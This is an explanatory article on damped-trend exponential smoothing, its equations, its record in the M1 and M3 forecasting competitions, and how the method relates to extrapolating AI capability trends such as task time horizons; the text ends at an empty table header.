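# Damped-trend forecasting, and whether its record applies to AI progress

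## What do forecasters mean by a damped trend and by naive extrapolation?

Damped-trend forecasting is a statistical method that extends a series of past measurements by continuing the recent trend but adding less at each step ahead. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed it for automatic systems such as those that manage inventories, after a large comparison of methods had shown that straight-line trends often overshot. Researchers still use it as a benchmark for newer methods (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2022, *Wielding Occam's razor*). The choice between extending a trend and flattening it matters for artificial intelligence because several measures of AI progress have grown exponentially for years, and people disagree about how long that can last.

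*Trend methods*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, uses the example of passengers on Australian airlines, whose number rose from 66.36 million in 2012 to 72.60 million in 2016. One forecast repeats the 2016 figure every year. Another adds the recent yearly gain, about 2.1 million, each year. In the damped forecast in the table, each yearly gain is 80% of the one before, an arbitrary rate that keeps the arithmetic simple.

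| Forecast, in millions of passengers | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 72.60 | 72.60 | 72.60 | 72.60 | 72.60 |
| Trend extended in a straight line | 74.60 | 76.70 | 78.80 | 80.91 | 83.01 |
| Damped trend | 74.18 | 75.53 | 76.60 | 77.46 | 78.15 |

The straight line and the damped trend differ by less than half a million after one year and by almost five million after five. The damped forecast eventually levels off just under 81 million, while the straight line keeps rising without limit.

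### Two meanings of "naive"

*Some simple forecasting methods*, from the same textbook, defines the naive forecast as one that sets every future value to the last observation. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) also calls it the random-walk method. It serves as a minimum standard in forecasting competitions, because a method that cannot beat it has extracted nothing useful from the history of the series.

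In writing about AI, by contrast, "naive extrapolation" usually means projecting a trend forward at full strength. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, track the length of software tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. "Naively extrapolating the trend", they write, puts that length above one month of work between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise applies "naive extrapolation" to a continuing acceleration in AI research. Critics who call such projections naive mean the same procedure, and object that it ignores anything that might change the trend.

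Writers on AI don't all use "naive extrapolation" the same way. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* applies it to people who judge future AI by what present systems can do, which is close to the competitions' sense. A reader who brought the usual AI meaning to the competition literature would read praise for a flat forecast as praise for a forecast of unending growth. "Straight-line extrapolation" is a safer name for extending the latest trend indefinitely without damping.

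### The parts of a forecast

Any single observation contains noise, chance variation that is little help in predicting the future. The level is a method's estimate of the current value of the series with the noise smoothed out. For the airline passengers in 2016, the level is 72.50 million, slightly below the recorded 72.60 million, and the straight line starts from the level. The trend is the method's estimate of the change per step, in this case 2.102 million a year.

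The forecast origin is the last date whose data the forecaster may use, and the lead time is the time from the origin to the date being forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast how long a software task AI models would be able to complete by the end of the year, a lead time of almost twelve months. The best model at the time could complete tasks of about five hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Task lengths had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She allowed for a possible acceleration and guessed 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a new model's task length at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide enough to obscure both the level and the trend.

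To test a method, researchers hide the last part of each series (the holdout), fit the method to the rest, and compare its forecasts with the hidden values. Gardner and McKenzie, following an earlier competition, held out the last 6 observations of yearly series, 8 of quarterly and 18 of monthly, across a collection of 1,001 series. A good fit to past data can't replace this test. Petropoulos and colleagues note that some models fit the past very well but forecast poorly, because the processes behind real data change.

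Gardner and McKenzie forecast each series from one origin only. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) describes a more robust procedure, the rolling origin, in which the tester moves the origin forward step by step and forecasts again each time. The accidents of a single origin partly cancel out across a thousand series, but not when there is only one AI series. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) runs a one-origin test on AI. It fits a trend to leading models released before coding agents took off and compares the projection with later models, but cautions that such a check cannot validate the future path.

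### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting competitions need error measures that work across series of different sizes, because an error of two million passengers would be modest for a national airline industry but huge for a small airport.

The absolute percentage error is the size of the miss divided by the actual value. A forecast of 10 against an actual value of 8 gives 2 ÷ 8 = 25%, while a forecast of 8 against an actual value of 10 gives 2 ÷ 10 = 20%. The symmetric percentage error divides by the average of the forecast and the actual value, so both cases give 2 ÷ 9 ≈ 22%.

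Hyndman and Koehler proposed the scaled error, which divides a forecast's error by the average error of one-step naive forecasts on the data used for fitting. Between 2012 and 2016, the airline passenger count changed by an average of 1.6 million a year. If a forecast were fitted to those years alone, an error of 3.2 million would give a scaled error of 3.2 ÷ 1.6 = 2. A value above 1 doesn't necessarily mean the forecast is poor, because it may be for many steps ahead, while the naive forecasts are for only one. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, cites competitive methods whose scaled errors averaged 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data.

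The choice of error measure affects the case for damping. The same chapter gives the example of a fair die, whose average roll is 3.5. Always forecasting 3.5 gives an average percentage error of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%. The lower forecast does better largely because, when the roll is 1, a forecast of 3.5 is off by 250% and a forecast of 2 by only 100%. Percentage errors thus favor forecasts that are too low. On a rising series, a damped forecast normally lies below the straight line, so part of its advantage on this measure could come from the measure itself. The symmetric version favors forecasts that are too high. When the actual value is 10, a forecast of 9 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 11 scores 9.5%.

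*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) finds that every measure of forecast accuracy proposed so far can fail on some type of series. Hyndman and Koehler recommend none of the measures used in the M-competition of 1982 or the M3-competition of 2000, two of the best-known tests of forecasting methods, partly because values at or near zero make those measures infinite or meaningless. A narrow win on several measures is therefore better evidence for a method than a large win on one.

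Mean and median errors can also rank methods differently. Suppose method A misses by 2% on four series and by 92% on a fifth, while method B misses by 10% on all five. Method A has the better median (2% against 10%) but the worse mean (20% against 10%). Something similar happened to FORSYS, a commercial system that damps the trend in every series. According to Gardner and McKenzie, it generally had the best median percentage error in the 1982 competition but a poor mean, because damping every series led to a few extremely large errors. The median describes the error on a typical series, and someone forecasting only one series can't be sure that it is typical.

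### Growth on a log scale

Percentage errors become lopsided when a series grows by multiples. A forecast ten times too high is off by 900%, while one ten times too low is off by only 90%. On a log scale the two errors are the same size, because equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100.

Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a log scale. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to the logarithm of task length against the models' release dates, and found that task length doubled every 207 days. If *h* is the task length, *d* the release date, and *a* and *b* are constants, then log *h* = *a* + *bd* is the same equation as *h* = exp(*a* + *bd*). Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make this point in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, though they argue that an S-shaped curve is also plausible. Extending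 the line soon produces very large numbers. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects a seven-month doubling forward to AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030", although the figure is based on task length.

"Damping" therefore has two meanings for such a series. Suppose a quantity rose from 50 to 100 over the past year, and each later step is again 80% of the one before.

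| Way of extending the series | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line on an ordinary scale | 150 | 200 | 250 | none |
| Damped on an ordinary scale | 140 | 172 | 198 | 300 |
| Straight line on a log scale | 200 | 400 | 800 | none |
| Damped on a log scale | 174 | 271 | 387 | 1,600 |

Damping on the ordinary scale shrinks the yearly gain from the start. Damping on the log scale lowers the growth rate, from 100% a year to 74%, then 56%, then 43%, but the yearly gain keeps rising for several years. The log-damped forecast stays above the straight line on the ordinary scale for 29 years. So if two people expect AI progress to "slow down", one may mean smaller yearly gains and the other a lower growth rate.

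*Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005) distinguishes damped additive trends, which start from a constant amount per step, from damped multiplicative trends, which start from a constant growth rate. The 1985 method is additive. Its formula can also produce exponential trends, but Gardner and McKenzie called this "probably a dangerous option" for an automatic system. So their evidence concerns the top two rows of the table, while arguments about AI mostly concern the bottom two.

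A log scale can also mislead, because equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

### The AI series, and the question they raise

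Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It depends on spending, chip output and electricity supply. Benchmark scores usually record the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly, so they cannot exceed 100%. Kwa and colleagues observe that models approach the maximum score on new benchmarks ever faster. A capability index statistically combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that analysts can compare models from different years.

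Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time unless another success rate is given. It has no upper limit. METR (2026) stresses that this length is the time a human would need, not the time an AI can work on its own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. People disagree about how well time horizons describe ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from a capability index with OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and finds the estimates 33 times too long at an 80% success rate.

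For business series, the advice to damp is well established. Gardner concluded in 2005 that it was still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series. But his conclusion is about averages over large collections, and damping requires no knowledge of what any one series measures. The airline forecasts don't account for why people fly, and none of them could have foreseen the collapse of air travel in 2020.

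Damping a trend gives better forecasts on average across thousands of business series, but AI forecasters have only a handful of series and partly know what drives them, so it is an open question whether they should use the same rule. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that the best forecast comes from understanding the process behind a trend, as an epidemiologist does with the spread of a disease. Without that understanding, the essay assumes by default that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, which is a much bolder rule than damping. Ge and colleagues in effect reply that new breakthroughs have kept AI's growth exponential and that nobody can guarantee more of them.

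## How does the damped-trend method compute a forecast?

The damped trend is a small change to a method that Charles Holt developed in the 1950s with support from the US Office of Naval Research. Holt's 1957 memorandum on it stayed unpublished until 2004, according to Gardner, though the ideas became widely known in 1960. Both methods are forms of exponential smoothing, which gives older observations less weight.

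### Holt's linear method

A forecaster who uses Holt's method maintains running estimates of the level and the trend, and updates both whenever a new observation arrives.

Level: ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

Trend: bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)bₜ₋₁

Forecast: ŷₜ₊ₕ = ℓₜ + *h*bₜ

Here yₜ is the observation at time *t*, ℓₜ is the level, bₜ is the trend, and ŷₜ₊ₕ is the forecast for *h* steps later. The smoothing parameters α and β lie between 0 and 1. The new level is a weighted average of the latest observation, which has weight α, and the value that the old level and trend predicted for it. The new trend is a weighted average of the latest change in level, which has weight β, and the old trend.

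For the Australian airlines, the level in 2015 was 69.92 million passengers and the trend was 2.102 million a year, so the forecast for 2016 was 72.02 million. The airlines carried 72.60 million. With α at about 0.83, the new level is 83% of the way from the forecast to the observation, at 72.50 million. The fitted β is almost zero, so the trend hardly changes even when the forecast is far off. In 2010 the passenger count exceeded the forecast by nearly 8 million, and the estimated trend rose only from 2.101 to 2.102 million. The trend is therefore close to the average yearly gain since 1990, and well above the gain of about 1.6 million a year over the last few years.

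### Adding the damping parameter

Gardner and McKenzie multiplied the old trend by φ wherever it appears.

Level: ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁)

Trend: bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)φbₜ₋₁

Forecast: ŷₜ₊ₕ = ℓₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)bₜ

The forecast equation follows from the other two. The one-step-ahead forecast is ℓₜ + φbₜ. If the next observation matches it exactly, the level rises by φbₜ. This rise equals the damped old trend, so the new trend is φbₜ whatever the value of β. The following step adds φ times this new trend, which is φ²bₜ, and the one after that adds φ³bₜ.

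To simplify the sum, call it *S*. Multiplying it by φ gives φ*S* = φ² + φ³ + … + φʰ⁺¹. Subtracting this from *S* leaves *S*(1 − φ) = φ − φʰ⁺¹, so *S* = φ(1 − φʰ)/(1 − φ). If φ is between 0 and 1, φʰ shrinks towards zero as the lead time grows, and the forecast approaches a limit:

ℓₜ + φ/(1 − φ) × bₜ

The forecast's total growth from the current level approaches a limit of φ/(1 − φ) times the current trend, which is 9 times the trend when φ is 0.9. With that φ, a level of 100 and a trend of 10, the damped forecast is 109 after one step, 117.1 after two and about 158.6 after ten, while a straight line reaches 200 after ten. The damped forecast never passes 190. Other values of φ give very different forecasts from the same level and trend.

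| φ | 1 step ahead | 10 steps ahead | 50 steps ahead | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 108 | 135.7 | 140.0 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 109 | 158.6 | 189.5 | 190 |
| 0.98 | 109.8 | 189.6 | 411.6 | 590 |
| 1 | 110 | 200 | 600 | none |
| 1.05 | 110.5 | 232.1 | 2,298 | none |

When φ = 0, the trend drops out and the forecast stays flat at the level. If α = 1 as well, the level is the last observation, and the result is the naive forecast. When φ = 1, the equations are Holt's. When φ is above 1, each step adds more than the one before, and growth is exponential.

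Gardner and McKenzie didn't explain why they thought a φ above 1 was dangerous in an automatic system, but the inventory systems they had in mind need thousands of forecasts every period, more than anyone can inspect, and the error from a slightly high φ compounds. In the table, raising φ from 1 to 1.05 changes the forecast by half a unit after one step and by almost 1,700 after fifty. They didn't go above 1 in their own parameter search. Gardner later repeated the forecasting researcher James Taylor's objection that a φ above 1 is a clumsy way to model exponential growth, because the trend equation still averages differences between levels rather than growth rates.

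A later version of the method begins damping at the second step, so the first step adds the full trend. Gardner explains that the two versions produce the same forecasts once a least-squares fit has chosen their parameters and starting values, because their estimated trends differ by a factor of φ. But entering a level of 100 and a trend of 10 by hand gives a limit of 200 in the later version, instead of 190.

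### Fitting the parameters

For each series, Gardner and McKenzie looked for the values of α, β and φ that gave the lowest average squared error when forecasting each observation from the ones before it. They took the starting level and trend from a straight line fitted to the data. They first tried eight combinations, setting each parameter to 0.33 or 0.67, then searched around the best one in ever smaller steps. An IBM personal computer took about five hours to process all 1,001 series.

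Software now usually applies maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models*, write the damped trend in a form suited to this method, with normally distributed errors of constant spread. Under that assumption, maximum likelihood picks the parameters that give the smallest squared one-step errors, so the newer procedure gives much the same result as the older one. It also estimates the starting level and trend.

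Starting values can greatly affect a forecast's accuracy. The researchers who first analyzed the 1,001 series started Holt's method by forecasting backward through the data, which often produced negative starting forecasts. When Gardner and McKenzie changed the starting values, the mean percentage error of Holt's method 18 steps ahead fell from 48.3% to 24.8%. Gardner also describes a 1991 re-examination of the same series that found little effect from starting values, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Still, the poor long-range record of Holt's method evidently came partly from how people ran it, and a fair test of damping has to compare it with Holt's method using the better starting values, as Gardner and McKenzie did.

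A more basic difficulty is that the forecaster chooses φ by how well it predicts the next step, although φ has its largest effect on distant forecasts. In the table above, a φ of 0.8 and a φ of 0.98 give one-step forecasts of 108 and 109.8. If one-step forecasts are typically off by 5, it takes a long history to tell which value is better. Yet the long-run forecasts level off at 140 and 590.

*Trend methods* recommends keeping φ between 0.8 and 0.98. Below 0.8 the damping is very strong, and close to 1 a damped model is impossible to tell from an undamped one. The second point holds over the short lead times of most business forecasts, but in the long run even φ = 0.98 imposes a ceiling. Total further growth is limited to 4 steps' worth of the current trend at φ = 0.8 and 49 steps' worth at φ = 0.98.

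A forecaster could instead choose the parameters that minimize errors many steps ahead. Svetunkov and Kourentzes show in *Model parameter estimation with trace forecast likelihood* that this pulls the smoothing parameters towards zero, and more strongly at longer lead times. The level and trend then respond less to each new observation. This helps if the model is wrong, because it removes parameters that the series doesn't need, but if the model is right, the parameters shrink too far. There are also fewer long-range errors to use. A series of 30 observations yields up to 29 one-step errors but at most 20 ten-step errors, and those 20 contain much less information than 20 independent errors would, because the ten-step periods overlap.

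### Damping growth on a log scale

To damp a growth rate, a forecaster can take the logarithm of each observation, apply the same equations, and convert the results back. Additions on the log scale become multiplications on the ordinary one. If the series stands at ℓ and grows by a factor *r* per step, the forecast is

ℓ × *r*^(φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

and its limit is ℓ × *r*^(φ/(1 − φ)). The fraction φ/(1 − φ) still counts the steps' worth of growth to come, but that growth now compounds.

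If a series grows 4.5-fold a year, a forecast with φ = 0.9 applied yearly allows nine more years' worth of growth, a factor of 4.5⁹, or about 757,000. If the same series is recorded monthly, a forecast with φ = 0.9 applied monthly allows only nine more months' worth of growth, a factor of 4.5 to the power 9/12, or about 3.1.

| Further growth (multiples) | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Limit |
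|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damping | 4.5 | 1,845 | 3.4 million | none |
| φ = 0.9 applied yearly | 3.9 | 256 | 6,746 | 757,000 |
| φ = 0.9 applied monthly | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

A φ learned on monthly sales therefore cannot be applied unchanged to yearly data. To allow the same 757,000-fold growth in monthly steps, φ would have to permit 108 months' worth of growth, so it would be 108/109, or about 0.991, which is above the textbook's usual maximum. Conversely, a monthly φ of 0.9 has the same limit as a yearly φ of about 0.43, far below the usual minimum. The meaning of the textbook's range also depends on the time step. For this series, φ = 0.98 permits about 465-fold further growth if applied monthly and about 10³²-fold if applied yearly.

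Even when φ is correctly converted to a new time step, it may be wrong for the new series. In a sample of 111 series, Gardner and McKenzie's fitting procedure gave a φ below 1 for only about 20% of the yearly series, but for more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly ones. Most of the yearly series had strong trends, while the trends in the others were far more erratic.

With a yearly φ of 0.9, damping would limit this series to eightfold growth on the ordinary scale, compared with 757,000-fold on the log scale. If the series has just reached 100, its latest yearly gain is 77.8, so the ordinary-scale limit is 100 + 9 × 77.8, or 800.

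AI companies release models at irregular intervals, which further complicates the forecast. *Gaussian Process Kernels for Popular State-Space Time Series Models* (2016) describes a damped trend for unevenly spaced measurements, but notes that φ does not depend on the length of the gap, so a week between two measurements damps the trend as much as a year does. One remedy is to define φ per year and raise it to the power of the number of years elapsed. A yearly φ of 0.9 then becomes about 0.95 over six months.

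### Taylor's damped multiplicative trend

It is also possible to damp a growth rate without taking logarithms. Carl Pegels had proposed in 1969 a smoothing method whose trend is a ratio between successive levels. Taylor (2003), in *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend*, added φ to it. If *r*ₜ is the estimated growth factor per step, the equations are:

Level: ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁*r*ₜ₋₁^φ

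Growth factor: *r*ₜ = β(ℓₜ/ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)*r*ₜ₋₁^φ

Forecast: ŷₜ₊ₕ = ℓₜ × *r*ₜ^(φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

For a given level and growth factor, the forecast is the same as with damping on a log scale, but the two approaches usually estimate those quantities differently. Minimizing squared errors on the ordinary scale gives most weight to the periods when the series was large, while a fit on the log scale gives a 10% miss about the same weight whenever it occurred.

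Taylor's forecasts can curve upward before leveling off, which forecasts with additive damping cannot do. With φ = 0.9 and a level of 100, the forecast for a series growing 10% per step rises by 9.0 in the first step and 8.7 in the second, so its gains shrink from the start. For a series growing 20% per step, the forecast rises by 17.8 and then 18.8, so it curves upward at first. Its gains shrink later, and it eventually levels off too.

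Taylor accepted that more real series might have multiplicative trends than additive ones. But he expected Holt's additive forecasts to be safer for a large batch of mixed series because they are more conservative, and he added damping to make the multiplicative version safer too. His tests on monthly series from the M3-competition were encouraging. However, *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*, from the same online textbook as the airline example, leaves out all multiplicative trends because "they tend to produce poor forecasts".

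Smyl and colleagues find that taking logarithms often leads to explosive forecasts, while many business series grow faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. Their example is the quarterly revenue of Amazon Web Services, where a linear trend forecasts too little and an exponential trend too much. They accept that strong trends eventually slow, but argue that for a technology or a successful start-up the slowdown may be far off and its date unknown. Their method estimates from the data where growth lies between linear and exponential, rather than relying on damping.

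### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 95%. The smoothing equations alone can't produce one because they don't describe chance. Gardner and McKenzie derived their intervals from statistical processes for which the damped trend is the best possible forecast. In the main process, each change in the series tends to be φ times the previous change, plus the effects of random shocks. McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, later interpreted φ as a measure of how persistent the trend is.

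The width of the interval depends on how far a single surprise carries into later forecasts. Suppose an observation comes in one unit above its forecast. The level rises by α and the trend by αβ. Under Holt's method, the forecast for *j* steps later then rises by α + αβ*j*, which grows without limit. Under the damped trend it rises by α + αβ(φ + φ² + … + φʲ), which levels off. SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* gives the variance of the forecast error *h* steps ahead as

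σ²(1 + *c*₁² + *c*₂² + … + *c*ₕ₋₁²)

where σ² is the variance of the one-step errors and *c*ⱼ is the effect just described. At long lead times, the width of the interval grows roughly with *h*^1.5 under Holt's method and with the square root of *h* under the damped trend.

In the example with level 100 and trend 10, suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and σ = 5. One step ahead, both methods have a 95% interval of about ±10. Ten steps ahead, the interval is 168 to 232 under Holt's method and 131 to 186 under the damped trend with φ = 0.9. Each method's central forecast falls outside the other's interval. The formula assumes that the model and its φ are correct, so neither interval accounts for the forecaster choosing the wrong amount of damping, which may be the largest source of uncertainty at long lead times.

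If the forecast is made in logarithms, the interval is lopsided once converted back, because "plus or minus" becomes "times or divided by". A range of ±0.69 in natural logarithms extends from half the forecast to double it. Without taking logarithms, a forecaster can instead assume that errors grow in proportion to the forecast. *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, also from the online textbook, shows that this assumption changes the interval but not the central forecast, given the same parameters. For models with no known variance formula, software can simulate thousands of possible futures and take the interval from their percentiles, as *Forecasting with ETS models* describes.

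Intervals computed from formulas tend to be too narrow in practice. Gardner points out that errors on new data are usually much larger than errors on the data used for fitting, and he expected the assumption of normally distributed errors to make the problem worse. His alternative used the fitted damped trend's errors at each lead time to set limits without assuming a normal distribution. On the series from the 1982 competition, these intervals contained the actual values about as often as intended, but a critic found that they were sometimes too wide to be useful in practice.

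## What did the forecasting competitions find?

Statisticians began testing forecasting methods on large numbers of real series around 1970. In 1974, Paul Newbold and Clive Granger compared several methods on 106 series and found that averaging the forecasts of different methods improved accuracy, according to Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. Some of their colleagues were doubtful, and one objected that the right model for a series would already give the best possible forecast, so averaging could help only if the analyst's model was wrong.

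### The 1979 study

Five years later, *Accuracy of Forecasting* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1979) compared a wider range of methods on 111 series. Many academic statisticians favored the Box–Jenkins, or ARIMA, approach. In this approach, the analyst studies a series, chooses an equation that links each value to earlier values and earlier random shocks, estimates its parameters, and checks whether the errors still contain a pattern. Makridakis and Hibon told the Royal Statistical Society that simple exponential smoothing, which estimates a level but no trend, had forecast more accurately than Box–Jenkins.

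In the discussion, which became personal, Maurice Priestley argued that a method's performance depends on the model the series really follows and on the analyst's ability to identify it. Chris Chatfield suspected that the analysts were the problem, writing that "these authors are more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". W. G. Gilchrist wondered whether the starting values were the problem, because Makridakis and Hibon had not obtained them by forecasting backward through the data. They told Priestley that the evidence contradicted his theory, and advised Chatfield to read some psychology on bias.

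The mathematics supported the statisticians. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) later said that the findings would have been impossible if the models had been correct and the future had been like the past. The two sides disagreed about whether business and economic series meet those conditions.

### The first Makridakis competition

Makridakis answered the charge of incompetence by letting experts run the methods. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the results of 24 methods on up to 1,001 series. Forecasters now call this study the M-competition or M1. The collection had 181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly series from companies, industries, national economies and population statistics. The organizers filled quotas for each type instead of drawing a random sample. Three methods,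 including Box–Jenkins, were run on only 111 of the series, taking every ninth one. Box–Jenkins took an expert more than an hour per series.

The longest forecasts reached six years ahead for yearly data (a holdout of 6 steps), two years for quarterly data (8 steps) and only a year and a half for monthly data (18 steps).

No method was best on every measure. None of the leading methods differed significantly from trendless smoothing in average rank across all the series. But Holt's method ranked better than trendless smoothing on yearly and quarterly series, and worse on monthly series and on data from individual companies. The organizers thought the amount of noise explained much of this, because a complicated method has little pattern to detect when most of the movement in a series is random.

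The ranking also changed with lead time. One or two steps ahead, several kinds of exponential smoothing did well, with or without a trend. From three to six steps, Holt's method and similar methods were among the best. From seven steps onward, FORSYS, the commercial system that damps every trend, was the best. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that some of the sophisticated methods "extrapolate too much trend", which would explain why methods with no trend did relatively well against them.

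The organizers also tried fitting Holt's method to errors at the lead time being forecast instead of to one-step errors. They refitted it 18 times to each monthly series, once for each lead time, and found no significant difference in accuracy from the ordinary fit. So fitting to one-step errors was not the only reason straight-line forecasts did poorly at long lead times.

Averaging did well again. A simple average of six methods was more accurate overall than the individual methods in it. A more elaborate average, which weighted the methods based on their past errors, also did well, but not as well as the simple one.

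According to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page, Newbold objected in 1983 that a single competition could not settle such a complex issue. The error measures partly support his caution. The organizers left out a few series on which a method's average error exceeded 1,000%, so the published averages exclude the worst failures. One automatic method's average squared error was among the best on the 1,001 series and among the worst on the sample of 111. Average ranks and medians varied much less between the two sets.

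People forecasting by eye also tend to flatten trends, which Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos list among the known biases of human forecasters. The bias evidently didn't reduce their accuracy much on some series, since two studies found unaided judgment as accurate as the best statistical methods from M1, although two others found it less accurate.

### How much damping helped on the 1,001 series

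Gardner and McKenzie tested the damped trend on the M1 series with the same holdouts and seasonal adjustments. Their results include both the competition's original version of Holt's method and their own version, refitted with better starting values.

| Absolute percentage error, 1,001 series | Damped trend | Holt, refitted | Holt, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 1 step ahead | 8.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
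| Mean, 6 steps ahead | 17.9 | 19.7 | 21.6 |
| Mean, 12 steps ahead | 16.7 | 19.9 | 23.9 |
| Mean, 18 steps ahead | 21.7 | 24.8 | 48.3 |
| Mean, all lead times | 16.2 | 18.1 | 22.9 |
| Median, 18 steps ahead | 11.9 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| Median, all lead times | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The damped trend had a mean error of 16.2%, against 22.9% for Holt's method in the published M1 results. At 18 steps ahead, its error was less than half as large. Most of the difference came from better starting values, which account for 4.8 of the 6.7 percentage points overall and 23.5 of the 26.6 points at 18 steps. Damping accounts for the remaining 1.9 and 3.1 points. Compared with Holt's method with the better starting values, damping reduced the mean error by about 10% overall and about 13% at 18 steps, the longest lead time.

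The organizers had caused the problem while trying to remove any disadvantage the smoothing methods might have had. After the 1979 discussion, they changed several procedures, including how they got the starting values for exponential smoothing, which they now found by forecasting backward through the data, as Box–Jenkins analysts did. To begin the backward pass, they took the last observation as the level and the average of the last few changes as the trend. On a noisy series, a few recent changes can give a very wrong trend, which the backward pass then carries to the start of the data.

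Bad starting values seem to have ruined the forecasts for a limited number of series. On the full collection, refitting cut the mean error from 22.9% to 18.1% but left the median at 8.8%. On the sample of 111 series, refitting cut the mean only from 19.7% to 18.9%, and damping lowered it further to 16.1%. Damping therefore explains most of the gap between the original Holt results and the damped trend on the sample, but less than a third of it on the full collection.

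Damping helped only a little on a typical series. It cut the overall median error from 8.8% to 8.4%, but at four and six steps ahead the median was slightly higher than with Holt's method. In the sample of 111 series, damping raised the median error at 18 steps from 13.6% to 15.5%. Mean error fell more than median error, which suggests that damping helps mainly by preventing some very large errors. Part of the drop in the mean may come from the measure, since percentage errors favor low forecasts.

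The table's figures for 12 and 18 steps come entirely from monthly series, so they describe forecasts only a year and a year and a half ahead. The yearly series drop out after six steps and the quarterly ones after eight, which is probably why the damped trend's mean error is lower at 12 steps than at 6. Gardner and McKenzie doubted that any of the methods they compared had practical value beyond about 12 steps.

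They also compared the damped trend with the two sophisticated methods that had done best at long lead times in M1: FORSYS and a method by the statistician Emanuel Parzen. Parzen's method first tests whether a series has a "long memory", meaning a persistent trend, and models it differently if it has. On the sample of 111, the damped trend had a lower mean error than FORSYS up to 15 steps ahead, and about the same mean error as Parzen's method from 2 to 12 steps. Beyond 12 steps, Parzen's method had the lower mean error. Judged by median error, both methods were more accurate than the damped trend beyond 8 steps. In this 1985 comparison, the simple damped trend did not beat every method, but it came close to the best ones with far less work and was no less accurate at short lead times.

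Gardner and McKenzie considered FORSYS too cautious. When a series had a strong trend, FORSYS's forecasts were well below the data at long lead times. Their own method left most of the yearly trends undamped.

### M3 and the Theta method

The second competition, M2, ran in real time, and forecasters could use background knowledge about the series. Hyndman doesn't count it as strictly a time-series competition. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) reports the results of the third, which was much larger, with 3,003 series from business, demography, finance and economics, each 14 to 126 observations long. Makridakis and Hibon kept the M1 holdouts for yearly, quarterly and monthly data. Hyndman quotes them as calling the competition "a final attempt" to settle which methods were accurate.

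The most accurate method was Theta, with an average symmetric percentage error of 13.0%. ForecastPro, a commercial program that chooses between exponential smoothing and ARIMA models, followed at 13.2%. An average of three smoothing methods, including the damped trend, had an error of 13.5%. The damped trend alone, a free method that adds one parameter to linear-trend smoothing, had 13.6%. The naive forecast, applied after removing the seasonal pattern, had 15.5%. The damped trend therefore achieved about three-quarters of Theta's improvement on the naive forecast.

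Theta's inventors described it in a way that Hyndman calls "highly complicated and confusing", but he and Baki Billah later showed that it amounts to something simple. Theta averages two forecasts. The first is a straight line fitted to the whole history, and the second comes from simple exponential smoothing, which is flat. The average rises half as fast as the line. As Gardner summarizes the proof, Theta is simple smoothing with a fixed drift equal to half the slope of the fitted line:

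ŷₜ₊ₕ ≈ ℓₜ + *h* × *b*/2

where *b* is the slope of the line fitted to the whole series.

Theta and the damped trend both weaken the trend. Theta halves the slope immediately and keeps it there, while the damped trend starts near the full slope and gradually flattens. Their forecasts differ little at first. For the Australian airline series, if the fitted slope is 2.1 million passengers a year, both methods start from 72.5 million, and φ = 0.8, the forecasts are less than half a million passengers apart after five years.

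| Forecast, in millions of passengers | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
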